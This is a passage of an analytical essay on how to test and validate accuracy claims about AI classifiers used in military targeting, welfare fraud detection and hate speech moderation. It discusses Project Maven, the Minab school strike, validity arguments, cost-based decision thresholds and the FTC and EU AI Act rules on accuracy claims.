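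A 20-second check on whether the target is male would catch few of these errors. Even if a quarter of the 3,700 civilians were women and the check caught them all, 2,775 civilian men would remain on the list. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

### Maven and the strikes in Somalia

Results from use in the field might settle some of these questions, but militaries seldom record or publish the necessary data. Project Maven has the longest history. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines such detections with other intelligence.

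Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Bot Mutiny took the figures from an article in The Intercept, which cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The figures describe old models, so they are a poor guide to the current ones. They also measure object detection, which is an easier task than distinguishing fighters from civilians. A program that detected trucks perfectly would provide no evidence about whether the drivers were fighters.

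A 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha illustrates the difference between detecting a vehicle and classifying the people in it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. A commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection of the vehicle was correct, but whether the men were civilians is disputed.

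In other cases nobody can establish whether AI was involved. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior official said Maven had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths in war, asked about the role of AI, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of any, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official had described. Without a record of which strikes used the system, a tester can't compare those strikes with the rest.

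Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried to get around this problem by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before US forces began using Maven there, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. Airwars and The Intercept published the study together in November 2026. The first, second and last rows below give its published figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
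|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly two thirds of the increase. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

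A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effects from those of other changes at the time. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. It dropped the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules alone could have produced both more strikes and more deaths per strike. But Maven is partly meant to find more targets, so it may have led to some of the extra strikes. As Bot Mutiny reports, The Intercept itself considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

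The study therefore provides only weak evidence that Maven increased harm. Shabibi's main conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound, but the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If Maven had cut deaths per strike by a fifth, for example, the looser rules could have hidden the improvement.

The death counts are in dispute. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules of engagement and with the same investigators counting the dead.

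### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed at least 165 schoolgirls. The legal scholar Natali Gbele examines the strike in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard complex but was physically separate from it. According to internal US investigations reported by the New York Times, the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence that labelled the school as a military site. Investigators blamed human error and denied that the technology had caused the mistake.

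Intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against recent satellite imagery. The agency that supplies the imagery uses the Maven Smart System, which reportedly included Anthropic's language model Claude. Gbele argues that blaming the final human decision ignores the systems that filter and present intelligence beforehand. If Maven processed this target, it could have passed on the old label and made it look more reliable. But the published accounts don't establish that it did, so the strike isn't evidence that an AI system misclassified the school.

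The strike shows how an ordinary test could miss a fatal error. If a tester took the correct answers from the same database that supplied the targets, a system that classified the school as military would be scored as correct. The tester needs to draw a random sample of sites from the database and have people check them against current imagery and public sources. This was feasible in Minab, because journalists established from open sources that the building was a school.

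Even if the finding of human error is correct, it doesn't clear the system, because the people who should have checked the age of the data are part of it. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that evaluators should test the model together with its data, its operators, the chain of command and the pace of their work. That pace was extreme in Iran, where the US struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. A team that reliably catches old data when handling ten targets a day may miss it when handling a thousand.

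### Whether such tools protect civilians

Defenders argue that these systems prevent mistakes. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli military said its tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made its work more accurate. Palantir makes a similar claim about Maven. RUSI notes that a system can combine more sources than an analyst has time to read, which could in theory give a fuller picture of a potential target. Wolf sees no inherent reason for AI to make more false positives than people do. B., who had criticised the number of bombings, still trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

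There is also some evidence that software could address the causes of past mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analysed thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how civilians came to harm. In one, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the reported position of the threat with where the pilot was aiming might have caught the mistake. A program that checked every target against recent maps might have flagged the school in Minab.

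These are good reasons to build such tools, but not evidence that existing ones work. Shoker and Dorsey discuss a Pentagon report on an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% during an army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it measures speed rather than accuracy. The report also covers the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, which shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

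A tool with a lower error rate can still lead to more civilian harm if the army attacks more people. Suppose analysts working by hand approve 500 targets and wrongly mark civilians as fighters in 20% of cases, while a new system produces 37,000 targets and does so in 10% of cases. The number of civilians on the list rises from 100 to 3,700. Anyone who claims that a tool protects civilians should report the number of people wrongly marked as well as the error rate.

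Shoker and Dorsey want governments to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. Human Rights Watch goes further in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It argues that armies are adopting systems faster than anyone can test them, and that armies must not use real people to find out how a system behaves. It also argues that an army can't use time pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions when its own choice of method created that pressure.

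One difficulty with demanding prior proof is that no trial fully reproduces a war. Human Rights Watch itself says that simulations and operational tests give only a partial picture, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system in another. A moratorium would also lead to more deaths if some of the tools do prevent mistakes.

How much proof is required could reasonably depend on what the tool does. If software can only object to targets that people have already chosen, it can't add a civilian to the list. The main danger is that staff will check less carefully because they expect it to catch their mistakes. A system that nominates people for attack can put thousands of civilians at risk by itself, so an army should have strong evidence before using one. Under this rule, the check on the school could have gone ahead, but a list like the one +972 described would have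 had to wait for strong evidence.

### What a weapons review could test

Armies already have a procedure that could produce such evidence. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers software that only advises people. An army could run the review anyway, since its commanders need the same information to verify targets. Wolf's stages would be a convenient plan for the review.

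| Stage | What could go wrong | What reviewers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | The labels include people who are civilians in law | Have several independent lawyers classify a random sample of the training cases from full files |
| Choice of features | The system relies on habits that civilians share | Change one detail, such as an inherited phone or a relative in Hamas, and see whether the score changes |
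| Classification | Too many civilians score above the threshold | Measure precision separately for each range of scores, using evidence the system never had |
| Human confirmation | Reviewers approve everything | Plant files of known civilians among the real suggestions, with no possibility of a strike, and count the approvals |
| Identification and location | Somebody else has the phone, or the target isn't at home | Track volunteers who lend, lose and replace their phones, and count the false alerts |

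Classification is the hardest stage to test because there is little ground truth. An army that bombs a house may destroy the evidence about who was in it. Investigations after strikes would help. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court required an independent investigation after each targeted killing, which had to examine whether the army had identified the person correctly. Captured membership lists are another source. Reviewers could keep a newly captured list away from the system and count how many of the people on it score above the threshold. That would estimate the system's recall, although some lists, such as payrolls, may also include cooks and clerks.

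Measuring the false positive rate requires people whom the army has good reason to consider civilians, such as aid workers it has already vetted. The reviewers would need many of them, because even if a system classified all 2,000 civilians in a test correctly, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.15%. In a population of 2.3 million, that rate would mean about 3,400 people wrongly marked. Vetted aid workers are also easier to recognise as civilians than a militant's brother or a police officer, so the real rate could be higher.

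The test population has to come from the place where the army will use the system. Wolf gives the example of a model trained where the fighters belong mostly to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The model may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter, and then mark civilians as fighters in places where both belong to the first group. Reviewers also have to test the lowest threshold officers are allowed to choose, because officers may use it when targets run short.

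## Deciding which claims the evidence supports

A weapons review of this kind would produce several results, such as the classifier's precision and the share of known civilians whom reviewers approve as targets. Someone then has to decide whether the results together justify using the system. Buyers of hate speech filters and fraud models have the same problem, because vendors often make claims about something other than what they tested.

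A validity argument sets out each step from a test score to a claim, and the evidence for that step. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, simplifies this to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

### From a score to a use

Suppose a welfare office wants its model to trigger penalties because the model agreed with trained caseworkers on 92% of 1,000 old files. Its argument needs at least five further steps:

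1. The model would agree with the caseworkers about as often on this year's applications.
2. When the model and the caseworkers agree that a claim is wrongful, they are usually right.
3. The wrongful claims they find are usually deliberate.
4. Investigators who see the flags will catch most of the model's remaining mistakes.
5. Few enough honest people will still be penalised, and the office has the legal power to impose penalties in this way.

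The 92% supports only the first step, and only weakly if applicants or rules have changed. The second step needs a random audit, the third needs evidence of intent, and the fourth needs a trial with the investigators. The fifth is partly a decision about how many wrongful penalties are acceptable, which can't be settled by testing.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues argue in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that the evidence a claim needs depends on how far the claim goes beyond what was measured. They distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality that a tester can only infer. Accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions is a criterion, and a model that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably answer those questions too. Its Olympiad score is much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as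 a human expert, because expert reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability.

For Salaudeen and colleagues, a test that fails to support the broadest claim can still support a narrower one. A score may be good evidence that a filter matches the platform's moderators on reported posts in English, even if it can't show that the filter "detects hate speech". The vendor can then collect more evidence for the broader claim or make only the narrower one.

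### Why sound studies may not add up

An argument can fail even when a good study supports each step. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example about legal research. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant materials. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by an AI product. Neither study looked for omissions, so together they don't establish that memos checked by lawyers are nearly always sound. If the product leaves out a controlling precedent on a fifth of requests, and the lawyers' checks don't cover omissions, a fifth of the final memos will be defective even though both percentages are correct.

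Reynolds recommends comparing the end of one study with the start of the next on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the time period. In the legal example, the two studies differ on nearly all of them.

Two studies can also match on all five points and still mislead. Suppose an office tests two fraud models on the same files and has the same investigators check the flags:

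| | Wrong flags | Rejected by investigators | Honest people accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 400 | 396 (99%) | 4 |
| Model N | 100 | 54 (54%) | 46 |
| Both | 500 | 450 (90%) | 50 |

An office that knew only the number of wrong flags for each model and the overall 90% would choose N, expecting it to leave 10 honest people accused. In fact it leaves 46, compared with 4 for M. M's mistakes might come from missing payslips, which applicants can hand in, while N's come from faulty wage records that the investigators also trust. The correct calculation is

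P(honest person accused | model) = P(wrong flag | model) × P(investigator confirms | wrong flag, model).

The office can drop "model" from the last term only if investigators are equally good at catching both models' mistakes.

Nobody can discover this from totals alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that outsiders can't assess a validity claim without the results for each test item, but these details are rarely available. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for AI models of all kinds and found that 96.5% of the entries they checked lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results.

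Sometimes a tester can skip most of the chain. If independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of the office's final penalties, they measure the result that matters, and the office doesn't need to know how often the model agrees with caseworkers. Reynolds calls this "replacement". The findings apply only to the version of the model, the rules and the review procedure that the office tested, so a major change to any of them requires new evidence.

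Reynolds classifies each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved under a rule fixed in advance. In another invented example, a law firm will accept defects in at most 3% of final memos. One defect in 200 memos supports the claim, because the true rate is probably below 2.35% (a one-sided 95% bound). Two defects leave it unresolved, because the bound rises to 3.11%. Eighteen defeat it, because the true rate is probably at least 5.9%. The firm can collect more cases to settle an unresolved claim, but shouldn't report it as a pass in the meantime.

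### Claims of rising strength

The table applies this approach to a welfare model.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with our trained raters on this set | Labels the developer never saw, scored one rater at a time | The developer trained the model on some of the test files |
| It would agree with them on new applications | A random sample of recent applications, including ones staff would wave through | Agreement drops sharply on the new sample |
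| It finds wrongful claims | Thorough investigation of random samples of flagged and unflagged files | The raters and the model share a mistake, such as trusting a faulty wage record |
| It finds fraud | Evidence of intent for each wrongful claim in the samples | Most of the wrongful claims were honest mistakes |
| It helps investigators make better decisions | A randomised trial with an independent measure of the right decision | Investigators confirm wrong flags as readily as correct ones |
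| It is fit to trigger a penalty | Independent review of a random sample of penalties, a working appeal, legal authority and an error limit set beforehand | Wrongful penalties exceed the limit, or the law requires a finding that nobody made |

A system can fail the test in an early row and pass a later one. For example, a model that is more accurate than the caseworkers may look mediocre in the first row and excellent in the third. With its MiDAS program, Michigan skipped to the last row without establishing intent.

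The last row also requires the most data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of penalties are wrongful, reviewers would have to check about 300 randomly chosen penalties and find no mistakes. If they found one, they would have to check about 470 in total.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

An operator should flag a case if the expected cost of flagging it is lower than the expected cost of letting it pass. Let p be the probability that the case belongs to the category, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and passing costs p × C_FN, so the operator should flag when

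p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a council considers a false accusation four times as bad as a missed fraud, it should accuse only when the probability of fraud is above a threshold of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. For a file with a 70% probability of fraud, the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from an accusation and 0.7 from letting the file pass, so the council should let it pass. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If his maxim means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 0.91.

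Setting a threshold requires judging how bad a false accusation is relative to a missed case, but doesn't require putting an absolute value on either. That judgment is moral, and it belongs to whoever has authority over the category. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold doesn't fit the consequences of a mistake.

The formula also works in reverse, to show how bad an existing threshold implies each error is relative to the other. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56. If the score were a true probability, that threshold would imply that a needless investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case (0.56/0.44). But about half of the model's training files were labeled "investigation worthy". If only 7% of real applications deserved investigation and the developers had not corrected for the difference, a score of 0.56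 would mean a probability of about 9%. The same threshold would then imply that a missed case was about ten times as bad as a needless investigation.

Before using the formula, a tester therefore has to check that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of cases with a score near 0.8 belong to the category. The tester should use cases from the population named in the claim for this check.

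### When the probability is really a share of votes

A system trained on human labels may estimate the share of raters who would say yes, which can be very different from the probability that yes is correct. Suppose nine in ten caseworkers think a missing payslip means fraud, so the model gives each of 100 such files a score of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the office accuses all 100 people. If only 5 of them committed fraud, and the council gives a false accusation a weight of 4 and a missed fraud a weight of 1, accusing everyone produces a loss of 95 × 4 = 380, compared with 5 for accusing no one.

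The same confusion can make a platform too lenient about hate speech. Suppose a platform promises to remove posts that most users find hateful, and 60% of a very large random sample of users find the pest control post hateful. Most users then almost certainly find it hateful, so p is close to 1 and the platform should remove the post. If the platform put 0.6 into the formula instead, it would leave the post up.

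The share of raters who find a post hateful does belong in the formula if the platform counts overruling each user as a harm. If overruling someone who finds a post harmless counts four times as much as overruling someone who finds it hateful, the platform would remove the post only if more than 80% of users found it hateful. That rule is defensible, but it is a supermajority vote and should not be described as an 80% chance that the post is hateful. Applying it also takes a large panel, because if four of five raters say yes, the share of all users who would agree could be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

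### Abstaining, narrowing the use or refusing it

A system can send some cases to a person instead of deciding them all itself. Suppose we assign a loss of 4 to a false alarm, 1 to a miss and 0.5 to a careful human review that always reaches the right answer. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to pass cases where the probability that the classification applies is below 0.5, flag those where it is above 0.875 and send the rest to a person. If reviewers make mistakes, the range of cases worth sending them shrinks.

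To test a system that abstains, the tester needs results for the cases the system refers to people as well as those it decides. Suppose a filter decides 700 of 1,000 posts and gets 14 wrong, while moderators get 60 of the other 300 wrong. The vendor can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy on the posts the filter decided, but the platform's accuracy is 92.6%. The tester should also make the filter classify the 300 posts it referred. If it gets 90 of them wrong, the referrals prevented 30 errors. If it gets only 6 wrong, its error rate on those posts is the same 2% as on the rest, and the referrals added 54 errors.

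If a filter is meant to abstain on disputed posts, testers should also have several raters label both the posts it refers and the posts it decides. Alies and colleagues found that a classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which posts divide people, so a filter may confidently decide many disputed posts. In welfare, testers should also check whether the model refers applications from some groups more often, because referred applications take longer.

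Limiting a system to clear cases works only if someone can recognise a clear case before using the system on it. The HateXplain classifiers did better on undisputed posts, but a live post reaches a filter without any votes to show whether it is disputed. A welfare office could instead use a written rule, such as limiting the model to claims where an employer's payroll record contradicts the declared income. The tester then draws a random sample of the claims the rule admits, and later checks the logs to see whether staff have used the model on other claims.

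The office should write down this fallback before it sees the results. Reynolds warns against defining a narrower use afterwards around the cases the system happened to get right, since almost any system does well on cases chosen that way.

The office should refuse to deploy the system when the evidence rules out every useful version of the claim, or when a claim with grave consequences remains unresolved. Before the test, it should write down which results would lead it to refuse. If it can't name any, the test can't affect the decision. Refusing can also be a mistake, because the staff who keep doing the work may make more errors than the system would have. Running the system silently alongside the staff, with independent checks on the cases where they disagree, can show whether they do.

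### Whether accuracy can replace individual judgment

Some people would object to penalising anyone solely because of a flag, even if 99% of flags were correct. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example of the problem in 1977. A rodeo admits 499 people who have paid, but there are 1,000 people in the seats. Any given spectator is more likely than not to have got in without paying, and "more likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Yet it seems wrong for a court to order a spectator to pay on that evidence alone, because the same evidence would apply to someone who had bought a ticket.

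Defenders of statistical evidence reply that all evidence depends on generalisations. When judges believe a witness, they rely on their experience of how often such witnesses tell the truth. If officials wrongly penalise 50 people in every 1,000 and a model would wrongly penalise 10, keeping the officials means 40 more people in every 1,000 are penalised for something they didn't do. A model can also use evidence about the individual, such as an undeclared salary paid into her account.

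The best answer to this is that a hearing gives the accused a chance to change the result. She may be able to show that the office sent its questions to her old address, which no database records. Penalising people for what they did also gives them a reason to obey the law. If the office uses a model to penalise people for resembling past offenders, honesty no longer protects them from a penalty.

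The objectors are right about current law. Where a statute requires intent, someone has to find intent in the particular case, and a high accuracy rate at spotting discrepancies can't replace that finding. But the objectors' argument doesn't rule out using a model to choose which files to investigate, because the person under investigation can still respond before being penalised. The defenders' comparison of error rates is also a good reason for a legislature to reconsider a procedure that produces many mistakes.

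In war, a person on the list gets no hearing. A commander who knows that 90% of the people listed are fighters still has to decide whether there is doubt about each one, and the average alone leaves the same one-in-ten doubt about everyone. The treaty rule on doubt gives no percentage, so even a perfectly measured 90% would not settle whether an attack was lawful. Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that analysts may make more mistakes without it, which is an argument for using it to check their work.

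### What regulators require of accuracy claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has already acted against an accuracy claim it considered unsupported. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC's April 2025 complaint alleged that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent tests, and that its underlying model was suited only to academic writing. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

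Under the final order, which the FTC approved 3–0, Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its AI detectors unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. It also has to keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports. The order binds only Workado, but it gives other vendors a good idea of what the agency expects.

Workado's tool classified texts by whether a machine wrote them, which is a matter of fact rather than a moral judgment. A tester can create an answer key by collecting some texts from people and generating others. By contrast, a company accused of exaggerating how well it detects hate speech could reply that its critics used a different definition. The Workado case is still a useful precedent because the main allegation was that the company advertised its tool for general use when it worked only on one kind of text. A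 regulator could raise the same objection to a hate speech filter tested only on reported posts, without deciding what hate speech is.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to state that level and the metrics in the instructions for use, according to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*. Article 15 sets no minimum figure. It doesn't require providers to state who labelled the test cases, so a provider could declare 95% accuracy when it had measured only agreement with its own staff's labels.

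The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

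Whether fraud detection is covered depends on the kind of fraud and what the system does. Annex III, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that triggers the recovery of welfare payments is therefore covered. The annex exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but only in its entry on credit scoring.

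A model that only selects applications for an investigator is harder to classify. European Commission guidance excludes tools that only direct an application to the right caseworker, because they don't evaluate the applicant. A screening model like Amsterdam's is probably covered because its fraud score does, though a city could argue that the investigator decides eligibility.

Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list content moderation, so hate speech filters are mainly subject to the reporting rules of the Digital Services Act. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells an army a targeting system only for those purposes has no duty under the AI Act to declare how accurate it is.
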